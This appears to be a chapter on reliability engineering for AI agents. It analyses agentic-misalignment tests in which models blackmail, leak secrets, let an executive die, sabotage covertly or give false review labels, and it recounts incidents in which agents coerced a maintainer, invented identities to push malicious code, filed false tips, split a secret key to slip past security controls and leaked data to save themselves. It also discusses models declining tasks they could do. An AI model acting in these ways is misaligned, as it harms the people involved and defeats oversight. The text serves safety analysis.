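Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as a success when a system recognises that it can't support a conclusion and hands the matter to a person. This is sensible, but it can hide how much work the system leaves undone. When Lynch and colleagues let models decline to grade a transcript, the Claude models mostly declined, and none of them gave the correct label. GPT-5.5 never declined and was right 86.7% of the time. A car that stops whenever it is unsure is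 safe but doesn't complete its trips, so testers should report harmful actions, safe stops and completed tasks separately.

In other cases, the safe state is hard to identify. Lynch and colleagues put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of Marcus, the fictional founder of a startup that is closing. The files show a $35,000 payment to Marcus, and a lawyer has told him not to send investors any figures until she approves them. In one run, the model sent notices with an unapproved figure to 11 investors. It then left the payment out of a reply to an investor who questioned the total, and removed the payment from the accounts at Marcus's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

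In another run, the model recognised the problem and went to the opposite extreme. It passed information from the laptop to the lawyer and, after Marcus told it to stop, warned investors not to rely on the notice. A test that counted only altered records would have passed this run. On that measure, results ranged from 0 of 20 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 20 of 20 for DeepSeek V4.

The developers' published rules favour a third course, in which the safe state is to stop helping. OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model to refuse illicit requests and prohibits it from acting as a law enforcer. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, raising concerns or declining is preferable to drastic action on the model's own initiative.

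A calculation with invented numbers supports this choice. Suppose one in 1,000 companies that are closing down hides a fraud, and an agent reports 90% of the guilty founders but also 1% of the innocent ones. Among a million such companies, it would correctly report 900 founders and wrongly report 9,990, so only about 8% of its accusations would be true. A mistaken accusation to investors is also harder to put right than a mistaken refusal.

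Stopping can itself cause harm if the agent stops late. If it stops after the 11 notices have gone out and does nothing else, the investors are left relying on a wrong figure. The Cruise robotaxi had a similar problem, because pulling over is usually safe but was dangerous with a person under the car. The designers could prepare for this by naming the company's lawyer as someone the agent may contact. The message that counted as a leak in the test would then be an authorised report. Unless the designers decide whom the agent may contact, a tester has no sound basis for marking its behaviour right or wrong.

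### From a test score to a number of harmful acts

Suppose that agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and that one task in 10 million puts an agent in Alex's position. Both figures are invented. With a model that blackmails 96% of the time, as Claude Opus 4 did in the test, the expected number of harmful acts is

10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.96 = 0.96 per day,

or about 350 a year.

Suppose the developer retrains the model and it blackmails nobody in 100 test runs. By the 3/N rule, its true rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. Lynch and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method, the Wilson interval, in which the upper limit after no events in n runs is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. For 100 runs, this is 3.7%. If the model faced one such situation a day, a rate at that limit would mean 13 or 14 acts of blackmail a year. To bring the limit below one a year, the testers would need about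 1,400 runs without blackmail, and the result would apply only to situations like the ones they tested.

The exposure figure can come from the fault tree. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a threat or goal conflict, the agent can read something compromising in one in 100 of those, it can send mail without review in one in ten of those, and it has no way to raise concerns in one in ten of what remains. Multiplying these gives an exposure of one in 10 million tasks. If companies stopped reviewing outgoing mail, the third factor would rise from one in ten to one. The old model would commit nearly ten harmful acts a day, and the limit for the retrained one would rise to 135 a year, though neither model's test score had changed.

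As in the car's fault tree, each factor has to be conditional on the ones before it. An agent that reads a whole inbox is more likely than most agents to have permission to send replies. If half of such agents can send mail without review, an analyst who used the one-in-ten average for all agents would underestimate the number of harmful acts by a factor of five.

### Incidents with deployed agents

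In its 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic considered all of the exact scenarios it tested possible but thought it unlikely that any would occur in real life. Eight months later, an agent retaliated against a real person who had got in its way.

Matplotlib is a popular, free, volunteer-maintained library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the request. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent researched Shambaugh's background before writing a blog post attacking him. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts that it replied to Shambaugh with a link to the post. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

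The AI Incident Database's *Report 6870* (2026), which carries Shambaugh's own account, lists the agent's owner as unknown. According to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator later came forward anonymously and described a set-up with minimal supervision. The operator could have required approval before the agent published anything, without having to foresee a quarrel over chart software. This would probably have prevented the attack.

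The case fits most of the blackmail tree. The rejection blocked the agent's goal, and the agent could publish without review. But it could also have objected harmlessly by replying in the discussion, where it did post its link. An analyst who put "no route for concerns" under an AND gate would have concluded that this attack could not happen. It is more accurate to treat a missing route as making harm more likely.

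The case also shows a weakness in comparing exposure with weather. A car has no effect on the rain, but this agent searched for material to use against Shambaugh. Cars can affect their exposure to other hazards, for instance by driving too fast beside parked vans, but they don't seek those hazards out. Because the disposition D can bring about condition P, closing the inbox isn't enough if the agent can search the web.

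In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent in a cybersecurity test had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Alspach (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that the agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's real maintainer to approve the code. Nobody had instructed it to deceive people. The agent created its own means of influencing the maintainer, much as MJ Rathbun had gathered its own material.

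Several disclosures followed in the autumn. Anthropic announced on 9 October that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form against instructions, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key while trying to obtain another team's work, splitting the key into pieces to get past security controls. In November, *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) covered Hannah Fry's experiment with an agent called Cass. The experiment comes closest to the threat in the blackmail scenario, but it too was a situation somebody had set up.

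These cases show that agents can do serious unauthorised things outside a simulated office, but not how often they do. Mawson reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022. OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms, so the database must either group many cases together or miss most of them. Pan and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing how much agents are used. They want incident registries to publish how many agents are in use and how many hours they work or tool calls they make, much as Waymo publishes its mileage.

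### One disposition in many situations

The exposure calculation counts only one kind of situation. A model that is willing to blackmail people may also lie, leak or sabotage in other situations, in which case its disposition is a common cause of many harms. If it led to harm in 1,000 kinds of situation, each as rare as Alex's, the expected total would be 960 harmful acts a day instead of about one. The test would then be valuable for detecting the disposition, even though the blackmail scene itself is rare.

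*From 8B to Frontier* gives some evidence on this, because it ran several models through three of the original scenes:

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking secrets | Letting the executive die |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 78% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 49% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first two models seem to have a general disposition to do harm under pressure, and the last seems to have none. But Qwen 2.5 7B would have passed a test of blackmail alone, and Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% of runs but let the executive die in only 4%. The rate from one scene can therefore understate or overstate how often a model does harm in others. The scenes also differ in their emails, tools and scoring, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of disposition.

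Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero scores should also be interpreted with caution. The model identified the blackmail scene as a test, and a reader of the study suggested that this might explain its score. It also misbehaved often in two of the scenarios by Lynch and colleagues.

A shared disposition can also disable safeguards. Companies often use one model to check another, and Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Suppose an agent writes a harmful message in 4% of dangerous situations and a reviewing model misses 5% of such messages. If the two fail independently, a harmful message gets through in 0.2% of dangerous situations. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and approves half of its harmful messages, the rate is 2%, ten times as high. Lynch and colleagues found the two parts of this problem, the covert sabotage and the false labels,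 in separate tests.

### Uses that nobody listed

Carmakers can restrict a car to certain roads, speeds and weather, but designers of a general-purpose agent can't list everything people will ask it to do, so they can't estimate exposure for every dangerous situation. Few reliability claims about such agents would stay valid for long by the standard of Pan and colleagues. They hold that a reliability claim is valid only for specified operating conditions, and that the evidence for it no longer applies when the model, its instructions or its tools change.

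Designers can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the agent may do instead of trying to predict the situations it will face. An office agent has thousands of possible tasks but only a few ways to affect the outside world, such as sending, publishing, paying and deleting. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the agent like an untrusted account on a computer system, with only the permissions its task requires. A separate program that the agent can't override would check each action.

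The check still has to detect harm. In one run described in *From 8B to Frontier*, Gemma 3 12B wrote to Kyle under another employee's name, mentioned his wife and hinted at the affair without making an explicit threat. A filter that searches for threatening words would miss that message, and a reviewer who didn't know about the affair might miss it too. A rule that the agent may write only under its own name would have stopped the message, and a program can enforce that rule without interpreting what the message says.
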